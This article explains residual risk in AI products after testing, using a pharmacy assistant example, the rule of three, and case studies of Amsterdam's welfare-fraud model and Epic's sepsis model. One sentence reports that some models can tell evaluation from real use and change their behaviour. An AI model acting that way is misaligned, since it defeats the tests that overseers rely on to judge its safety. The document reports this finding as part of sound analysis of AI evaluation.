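# Residual risk in AI products after evaluation

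## What residual risk is and what a passed test shows

Residual risk is the risk that remains in a product after its makers have tested it and put safeguards in place. The term comes from general risk management, where it also applies to things like chemical plants and loan books. It matters for AI because organisations rely on test scores when deciding whether to release a system, and tests of fairness, accuracy and reliability cover only some of the ways a system can hurt people. Banks, US federal agencies, firms that sell AI in the European Union and the large AI developers all have rules, some imposed and some they wrote themselves, about what must happen after a system passes its tests.

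Suppose a software firm sells a pharmacy chain an assistant that answers customers' questions about medicines, mostly whether it is safe to take two of them together. Before release, the firm tests it on 10,000 questions. The assistant answers 97% correctly, and its accuracy is nearly the same for men and women, for older and younger customers, and for people writing in their first or second language. The other 3% of answers are overcautious or incomplete. None of the 10,000 answers tells a customer that a dangerous combination is safe. The chain expects a million questions a day. The firm now knows something definite about the harm its assistant will do, but not nearly enough to conclude that the assistant is safe.

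### Risk before and after safeguards

Risk combines how likely a bad event is with how bad it would be. This is roughly the definition in *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the voluntary AI guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes good effects. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces ISO's vocabulary unchanged. The narrower definition is enough for harm from a product.

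Inherent risk is the risk a system would pose without its safeguards. NIST's glossary entry *Inherent Risk*, which goes back to COSO's guidance on corporate risk, defines it as the risk "in the absence of any direct or focused actions by management". For the assistant, it is the harm that would follow if every dangerous answer went straight to a customer who believed it, with no warning on the screen and no pharmacist at the counter. Adding a pharmacist does not lower the inherent risk. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for turning test results into release decisions, but nobody has yet tried it on real products. R-BED classifies a system by its inherent risk, so that a strong safeguard cannot move a dangerous product into a milder category.

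Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are taken into account. ISO defines it as "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment can mean dropping the activity, removing the source of the risk, making the bad event less likely or less severe, sharing the risk through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keeping it. NIST's *Manage*, a page of suggested practices, instead defines residual risk as the "sum of all unmitigated risks", which it explains as documented risks that an organisation has chosen to accept or transfer.

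These definitions differ in important ways. ISO notes that residual risk can include risk nobody has identified, which a sum of documented risks leaves out. If a safeguard cuts a risk by nine-tenths, the remaining tenth is residual under ISO's wording. Under NIST's, it is unclear whether a mitigated risk counts at all, though NIST does advise organisations to list risks with "minimal mitigation". ISO treats insurance as a form of treatment, whereas NIST counts a transferred risk as residual. NIST seems right from the customer's standpoint, since insurance may pay for an injury but does not prevent it. NIST also uses more than one wording. *Framing Risk* quotes ISO's, and another NIST glossary entry, *residual risk*, lists three more. On the whole, ISO's sense is more useful for a product that has just passed its tests, because the total should include risks nobody thought to test for.

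Risk acceptance is the decision, by a named person or body, that the residual risk is tolerable for a stated use. The Bureau of Indian Standards text defines it as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", with a note that accepted risks stay under monitoring and review. No test score can determine whether a risk is tolerable. NIST sets no tolerable level and leaves the choice to organisations, sectors and lawmakers, while the EU's AI Act has its own legal test. NIST also warns against aiming for zero risk, because "not all incidents and failures can be eliminated".

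### What the two scores measure

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a system before real users, or people affected by its decisions, depend on it. The firm ran one for fairness and one for reliability.

To get a fairness score, the firm picks a rate, here the share of correct answers, and measures the gap between groups. It could instead use the share of applicants a lender approves or the share of innocent people a fraud detector flags, and a system can have a small gap on one rate and a large gap on another. A small gap in correct answers shows that errors are about equally common in the groups compared, but not how common they are, so an assistant that gave everybody dangerous advice at the same rate would get a perfect score.

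A reliability score measures how often a system does what it should, over many questions or over many tries at the same question. The score depends on what the tester counts as a failure, and a single failure rate doesn't show which kinds of failure occurred. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a study of how often language models give unsafe answers when sampled repeatedly, compares three definitions of failure: harmful answers only; harmful answers plus failures to refuse; and all of those plus gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time and Google's Gemma almost never did, but Gemma failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, well above the rate for GPT-OSS.

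Both scores also apply only to one configured system, Srivastava's term for the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and place of use. The firm tested its assistant with one database of medicines and one set of instructions, not a language model in general. If no pharmacist took part in the tests, the firm also did not test the combination of assistant and pharmacist that customers will deal with.

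### From a wrong answer to a loss

A wrong answer is not yet a harm. The customer may disbelieve it, or ask at the counter. An identity with three factors keeps these steps apart. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, set it out in February, and Srivastava took it up in November with credit to the earlier paper. In simplified notation:

$$E[L] = P(F) \times P(H \mid F) \times E[S \mid H]$$

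Here $E[L]$ is the expected loss, or average loss per use. $P(F)$ is the probability that the system fails on one use, $P(H \mid F)$ is the probability that a failure harms someone, and $E[S \mid H]$ is the average severity of harm when it occurs. The identity follows from the rules of probability, provided that harm comes only through a failure.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant calls a dangerous combination safe once in 10,000 questions, that one such answer in twenty leads a customer to take the combination and fall ill, and that an illness costs €20,000 on average. The expected loss per question is then

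$$0.0001 \times 0.05 \times 20{,}000 = 0.10 \text{ euros.}$$

Ten cents sounds like nothing. At a million questions a day it comes to 100 dangerous answers, five sick customers and €100,000, every day.

Test scores inform only the first factor, $P(F)$. The reliability score bears on it directly, and a fairness score can show whether errors are more common for some groups. Neither measures how many customers act on a bad answer or how ill they get. If the chain has a pharmacist check each purchase, and this cuts the middle factor from one in twenty to one in a hundred, the toll falls from five customers a day to one without changing the scores. The scores also wouldn't change if the chain later removed the pharmacists to save money and the toll rose again. Measuring the middle factor requires a different test, in which the tester forces failures and counts how many get past the safeguards.

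Srivastava and Sah illustrate the point with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in August 2012 before staff halted it. Their arithmetic is less convincing, because they derive a failure probability of about 0.98 from that single loss, treating it as an average. Under their further assumptions, better testing would have cut the loss by 90% and better oversight by 83%, which seems at odds with their argument that firms spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight. The case is still good evidence that when a system acts by itself, a failure can do most of its damage before anyone steps in.

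Expected loss is also an average, so it doesn't show how large the losses could be on a bad day. One faulty entry in the medicines database could produce thousands of wrong answers in one morning. Srivastava therefore asks for a separate estimate of the loss in a severe but plausible scenario. Srivastava also declines to put a price on harms such as lost dignity in order to add them to the financial losses.

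The identity leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, which can happen in two ways. The first is through intended behaviour. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, so the customer skips talking to a pharmacist who would have noticed that the prescribed dose was far too high. Every answer was right, so there is no $P(F)$ to estimate, only the probability and severity of such a harm. The second is through misuse, as when someone who wants to hurt a relative asks which combinations are dangerous and gets an accurate answer. The loss from misuse depends on how often people try, how often they get past the safeguards and how bad the result is. Srivastava notes that the number of attempts changes in response to the system and its safeguards. The February paper assumed that harm requires failure, but the November paper drops that assumption and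 treats the two routes separately.

### How much a clean run proves

The firm saw no dangerous answers in 10,000 questions, but this doesn't show that $P(F)$, and with it the expected loss, is zero. A simple statistical rule, the rule of three, gives an upper confidence bound on the probability of failure after such a run.

Let $p$ be the true probability of a failure on one question, and let the firm ask $n$ independent questions. Each comes out clean with probability $1-p$, so all of them do with probability $(1-p)^n$. How large could $p$ be before a clean run became a surprise, if a surprise means something with less than a 5% chance? The borderline value solves

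$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. If none of $n$ independent tests fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$. The approximation is good when $n$ is above about 30. Srivastava's exact calculation requires 299 tests without a failure to bound the rate below 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

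For the assistant, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At a million questions a day, an assistant that passed all 10,000 tests could still give 300 dangerous answers a day.

That figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true number may be zero. But a product with the hypothetical failure rate of one in 10,000, which made five customers ill every day, would answer 10,000 test questions without a failure about 37% of the time. The firm's product could easily have that failure rate and still have passed this test. To lower the upper limit to one dangerous answer a day, the firm would need about three million tests without a failure.

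Drug safety researchers have long faced this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the first discussion of the rule in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use, under regulators' requirements, when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. It also notes that the rule can overestimate how often an unseen side effect occurs. The same calculation applies to subgroups, so it also matters for fairness. If only 400 of the firm's questions came from people writing in a second language, the clean run bounds their rate of dangerous answers at 3 in 400, which is twenty-five times looser than the bound for everybody. Those users could therefore face a much higher risk than others even though both groups had the same test score.

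A test result also depends on how well the graders detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If the firm's graders were tired and missed two dangerous answers, its count of zero was wrong. Under Srivastava's rule, which seems right, a firm records residual risk as an upper bound or records that there is too little evidence to give one, and never treats the risk as zero by default.

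### When the tests do not come from real use

The rule of three assumes that the firm drew its questions independently and at random from the questions customers will ask. Few test sets are built that way. Someone at the firm wrote the questions, or generated thousands of them from a few dozen templates, and the sentences are tidy, with the drug names spelt correctly.

This matters more when failures are concentrated on certain questions. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested language models on templated questions, using every possible value of the parameters, and found that most failures occurred on a small subset of values. The pattern became clearer as more answers were sampled for each question, because one-off errors had less effect on the results while repeated failures remained.

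Suppose the assistant always gets one kind of question wrong, such as those where a misspelt brand name resembles another drug's. One in a thousand real questions is of this kind, but the test set has none. The assistant passes all 10,000 tests, yet customers get 1,000 dangerous answers a day, more than three times the supposed ceiling. The algebra is correct, but the bound holds only for questions like those in the test set, and customers also ask other kinds. Testing another 100,000 questions like the original ones would also have produced no failures. A random sample of 10,000 questions from real traffic would have included about ten of the bad kind, and the firm would have found the fault.

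Questions made from the same template are also less independent. If failure depends mostly on the template, 10,000 questions made from 50 templates carry little more information than 50 questions. With no failures, the rule of three then gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/50, or 6%.

According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a large expert review, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Drug trials do not have this complication. For such a model, even questions copied from real customers may not represent real use if something else about the set-up reveals that it is a test. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the same review for the broader finding that evaluations often fail to predict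 real-world performance.

### How risk survives a pass

Residual risk can outlast a good score in at least six ways, and more tests of the same kind help with only the first.

- There were too few tests. A clean run leaves room for a failure rate of up to about $3/n$, and heavy use turns a tiny rate into many failures.
- Nobody measured the property that mattered. The firm checked for dangerous combinations and never asked about doses for children.
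- The cases in use differ from the cases the makers built or tested the system on. The usual name for this is distribution shift, and a new drug or a bad flu season would be enough to cause it.
- The product runs in a different configuration. The provider, which makes the system or puts it on the market, tests one set-up; the deployer, which uses it, connects other data or drops a safeguard. Deployers may not realise, as NIST points out, that their use carries risks the developer did not see.
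- Something changes afterwards. A new model version or a rewritten prompt can make old results worthless, and for that reason Srivastava would give each piece of test evidence an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on.
- The system does harm without making an error, because its correct behaviour hurts someone or because someone puts that behaviour to bad use.

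## Amsterdam's welfare model: fair in testing, biased in the pilot

Between 2019 and 2023 the city of Amsterdam built a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city tested the model for bias, found some, corrected it and got a good result. It then ran the model on live applications in the summer of 2023, and bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

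The case is unusually well documented. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, asked for the city's code and documents in January 2023 and examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from handing over applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them and sent back totals for each group. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was a first. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, points out that independent audits of public-sector systems in live use are still rare.

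### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or turn up at the applicant's home, and the process can delay payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In an interview for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

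Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first reading. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them ending in a rejection, and a model that beat caseworkers without treating vulnerable groups worse. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much welfare has to pay it back. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

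Officials had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on an algorithm's risk profiles. Amsterdam therefore consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The city also published an entry on the model, *Researchworthiness*, in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. There it named several impact assessments and wrote that they had indicated "what the residual risks are". It did all this before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024.

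Criticism from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, led the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop altogether.

### How the model worked

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that works out a separate contribution for each piece of information, or feature, and adds them up to give a score. Staff can therefore see how much each feature raised or lowered the score. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's total assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, which are features such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal a person's background.

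The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. A flag did not automatically lead to rejection. Under the procedure in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer first checked whether the application merited investigation, a colleague then investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that members of that group commit more fraud.

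The training cases were also unrepresentative, because they included only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. More than 50% of them were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of the welfare population.

### The first test and four ways to count unfairness

The city first tried the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were mistaken. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely than Dutch nationals to be mistakenly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be mistakenly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model had not prevented these differences, presumably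 because other features carried some of the same information.

A mistaken flag is a false positive, a case the system flags that it should not have flagged. There are several ways to compare false positives between groups, and the choice matters a great deal here. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
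| Share flagged | flagged ÷ all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ applicants who were not investigation-worthy | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Statistical parity means that the same share of each group is flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, which indicates how far an investigator can trust a flag. By that measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants, but on the other three measures it was biased against applicants without Dutch nationality. The largest relative gap was in the false positive rate. Among applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, the model flagged 44% of those without Dutch nationality and 26% of those with it, a ratio of about 1.7.

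The same figures also give the model's accuracy. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants who were not investigation-worthy, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. Subtraction then shows that the model classified about 60% of Dutch applicants and 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly. If the city had measured fairness by the difference in accuracy between the two groups, as the firm with the medicines assistant did, it would have found a gap of two points and might well have passed the model.

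Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation hurts the person investigated, so each group should bear the same burden. They thought the false discovery rate reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable people.

### Why the measures conflict

The measures are tied together by arithmetic. The share of a group that gets a mistaken flag is the share that gets any flag, multiplied by the proportion of flags that are mistaken:

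$$\text{false positive share} = \text{share flagged} \times \text{false discovery rate}$$

The false positive share is 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 0.137 for Dutch applicants and 0.5304 × 0.3333 = 0.177 for the others. A city that wants both the false positive share and the false discovery rate to be equal across groups must therefore flag the same share of each group, unless its model never flags anyone wrongly.

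Matching all three of those measures is possible, but it does not make the false positive rates match. That depends on the base rate, which is how common the thing to be predicted is in the population concerned. The table implies base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch ones, at least according to the labels, which may themselves reflect biased investigations. Writing $b$ for the base rate,

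$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{false positive share}}{1-b}.$$

If the model flagged 40% of each group and 35% of those flags were wrong, the false positive share would be 14% for both groups, as the city wanted. The mistaken flags would fall on the 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants who didn't warrant investigation. Among those applicants, the chance of being flagged would be 26% for Dutch nationals and 35% for everyone else. The model could fully meet the city's measure and still leave an applicant who didn't warrant investigation about a third more likely to face suspicion for being foreign.

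Two theorems generalise this kind of conflict. Both came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to be arrested again. Critics had shown that its error patterns differed between Black and white defendants. Its defenders replied that defendants of either race with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider systems that give each person a probability score. They set three conditions:

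- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.6, 60% really are positive cases.
- Balance for the positive class: the people who really are positive cases have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: the people who really are negative cases also have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a system can meet all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Better data on the same features wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the system has the true probability for every combination of features. The theorem also applies to scores that people assign, whatever method they use.

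Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, treats yes-or-no flags. Her result uses the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, which is one minus the false discovery rate. It also uses the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the system misses. Out of all applicants, a proportion $b(1-\text{FNR})$ are rightly flagged. For every right flag there are $\text{FDR}/(1-\text{FDR})$ wrong ones, and these fall on the $1-b$ who should not get one. So

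$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, provided the system's flags are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If every flag were right, for example, the false positive rate would be zero in both groups, and their false negative rates could also be equal.

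These theorems rule out a system that is perfectly equal on every listed measure, but a bad model can still improve on all of them at once, so narrowing one gap doesn't always widen another. Amsterdam was trying to equalise only the false positive share, which is possible whatever the base rates are, trivially by flagging nobody. The theorems explain why critics could probably have found some measure on which Smart Check was unfair, but not why the model went wrong on the measure the city had picked.

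### The correction

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Reweighting leaves every past case and label as it was but changes how much each case counts when the model learns. The city did this by nationality only, in four steps:

- Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy counted for more.
- Non-Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy counted for less.
- Western applicants labelled not investigation-worthy counted for less.
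- Non-Western applicants labelled not investigation-worthy counted for more.

An example with invented numbers shows why this works. If 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants are investigation-worthy, weighting each of the 40 by 1.25 and each of the 60 by about 0.83 makes both groups count as 50. The weights are reversed for applicants who were not investigation-worthy, about 0.83 for the 60 Western ones and 1.25 for the 40 non-Western ones, so these also count as 50 in each group. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so features that stand in for nationality are less useful for predicting the label.

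The correction worked by the city's measure, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved scrutiny. The city wrote in the Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". Paul de Koning, the consultant who ran the pilot, recalled the reasoning at the time: "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

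After reweighting, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between nationalities in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. The city did not know this because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned officials in writing that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

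### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 the city ran the corrected model on all incoming applications, nearly 1,600 in total, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. (The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, dates the start of the pilot to April.)

The bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The model was meant to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose. Applications flagged by the model were about as likely to merit investigation as those flagged by caseworkers.

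The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile on performance. Sources also disagree about the pilot's basic design. Lighthouse Reports describes the model fully replacing the caseworkers' first reading, so that nobody could compare the two, but according to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications. Lighthouse Reports' account seems better supported because the newsroom published its group totals, although when the city re-ran parts of its own analysis for the journalists, the city could not reproduce all its earlier numbers. The accounts may disagree less about bias than they seem to, because a 22% gap can be real in the data and still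 be too uncertain to prove anything.

The uncertainty in the pilot's result depends on the number of mistaken flags. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women. If 80 men and 98 women were mistakenly flagged, the women's rate would be about 22% higher, but with no underlying difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance around 15% of the time. If the numbers were 160 men and 195 women, the relative gap would be the same but would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. The journalists also compared applicants by age, gender, citizenship and parenthood, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance.

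Small numbers don't explain the rise in investigations, however. For that the best explanation is the threshold. Lighthouse Reports concluded that 0.56 was too low, which is what one would expect from a model trained mostly on suspicious cases. Suppose half the training cases were investigation-worthy, 7% of real applications are, and the two sets differ in no other way. In the training data a score of 0.56 means a 56% chance, or odds of 0.56 to 0.44. Bayes' rule adjusts those odds for the lower base rate:

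$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096,$$

which is a probability of about 9%. On these assumptions the city would have been sending people to investigators on a 9% suspicion while reading it as 56%. The real mismatch was probably milder, given that the model's flags proved right about as often as the caseworkers' did. Still, the city could have checked this before the pilot by counting how many recent applications scored above 0.56. Raising the threshold would have cut the number of investigations easily enough.

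The reversed bias is harder to explain. Distribution shift may be one cause. If the applicants of summer 2023 differed from those in the old files, a correction sized to the old gap between nationalities could have overshot, which would explain why mistaken flags moved towards Dutch applicants. Distribution shift explains the change among women less well, because the city had not reweighted by gender, though the nationality correction might have affected women through features linked to both gender and nationality.

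The labels could also explain the change in measured bias. A flag counted as mistaken when enforcement staff decided that the application didn't merit investigation, which the city had conceded was a subjective call. If staff in the pilot applied a different standard from the experts in the first test, the measured bias could have changed even if the model treated people the same way.

Nobody has established which of these explanations is correct, and Lighthouse Reports calls the decline in performance "difficult to attribute". A longer pilot would have helped distinguish chance from a change in the applicants, since a gap due to chance tends to shrink as applications accumulate, while one due to a change in applicants may not. It would have revealed little about the labels. To check those, the city would have needed several people to judge the same applications independently, to see how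 often they agreed.

### Stopping, and whether it was right to start

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. De Koning explained that the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating." He and others on the team wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The council agreed with his decision the following April. The city roughly estimated that the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

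Groot Wassink applied a very strict standard when he declined to accept the residual risk. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the project failed because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination "with certainty". No finite test could have met that standard, just as 10,000 questions without a failure cannot prove a failure rate of zero. The city would have done better to decide before the pilot how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needed to detect a gap of that size.

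Some critics objected to the model for reasons that equal error rates would not have resolved. In November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to stop, arguing that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also doubted that the city should use AI on people in such a vulnerable position, and questioned whether a government may judge citizens by data on past behaviour. The Participation Council argued that running everybody's personal data through a model was excessive when only around 3% of applications are fraudulent. The model was also meant to flag honest mistakes, which that figure leaves out, but the council was right that most of the people scored would have done nothing wrong.

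The project's defenders reply that the pilot served its purpose, because the city tried the model for a few months, found that it didn't work well enough, and stopped before it could affect many people. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, argues that finding a good solution takes trial and error, and that "you have to pay that cost."

Both sides have a point, but some applicants faced investigations because of mistaken flags, and much of that was avoidable. In its first test, the city had checked the model's flags with no consequences for anyone. If it had done the same with the corrected model on the new applications of 2023, it would probably have seen the excess of flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, before anybody had to hand over bank statements.

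Stopping the pilot did not give applicants a fair process either. During development, the city had measured its caseworkers' decisions and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, as the model was in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, said in the Pulitzer Center article that going back to caseworkers was itself a decision, and that many of de Zwart's concerns also apply to caseworkers. Chen asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council, who had opposed the model from the start, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this.

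The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. In a 2024 letter to the council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has it. He announced a trial in which investigators would add random checks to those they already made on suspicion. Random checks would show how often people whom nobody suspects have errors in their files, information that Smart Check's training data lacked.

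## The Epic sepsis model: a good score and many false alarms

Epic's sepsis model warns staff in hundreds of US hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis. The first of its two versions did much worse in independent tests than Epic had reported. The second did about as well as reported, but most of its alerts were still false alarms.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs start to fail. About a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Its early symptoms are vague, but it needs prompt treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that associated each hour's delay in treatment with 4% higher mortality. Epic Systems makes the medical records software that more than half of US hospitals use, and the sepsis model runs inside it. Epic released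 version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### From a score to an alert

The model uses data from a patient's record, including age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, to produce a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, but a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

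Each hospital chooses the threshold at which the score triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked with version 1 in two Houston emergency departments. The threshold was 6, and the alert was a pop-up that interrupted doctors and nurses only when they opened the chart of a patient who had reached it. The clinician then had to decide whether to examine the patient, order blood tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the warning.

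Missing a case of sepsis can be fatal, while a false alarm takes up a few minutes of staff time and sometimes leads to antibiotics that the patient didn't need. Staff who get repeated false alarms also learn to ignore alerts. Andrew Wong, a physician who led several studies of the model, warned in Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions* that this alert fatigue makes other alerts seem less important too.

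### Version 1 outside Epic's own tests

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports. Epic gave the model's AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

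In 2021 a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (7%). At an alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the alerted hospitalisations therefore involved sepsis, about one in eight.

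Most of those 843 alerts gave clinicians little new information. Only 183 were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into about 38 alerted hospitalisations to find one such patient.

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher one. It also pointed out that the model would probably have found those 183 patients, whom staff might otherwise have missed. The first argument is fair about the number of alerts, although 6 was within the range Epic recommended. But a higher threshold would have missed even more sepsis cases than the two-thirds missed at 6, and it would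 not have improved the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Why the score fell

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed most of the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explained that Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, but billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, when they recognise it, but hospitals want help with the cases clinicians miss. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis."

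Wong and colleagues identify a related fault: the model uses antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the model appears to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. Blood tests can reveal the same suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 hospitalised adults in which another Michigan team measured this effect. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The figure fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

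In the Houston study, 2,253 encounters had both sepsis and an alert. The alert came after the sepsis had begun in half of them, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

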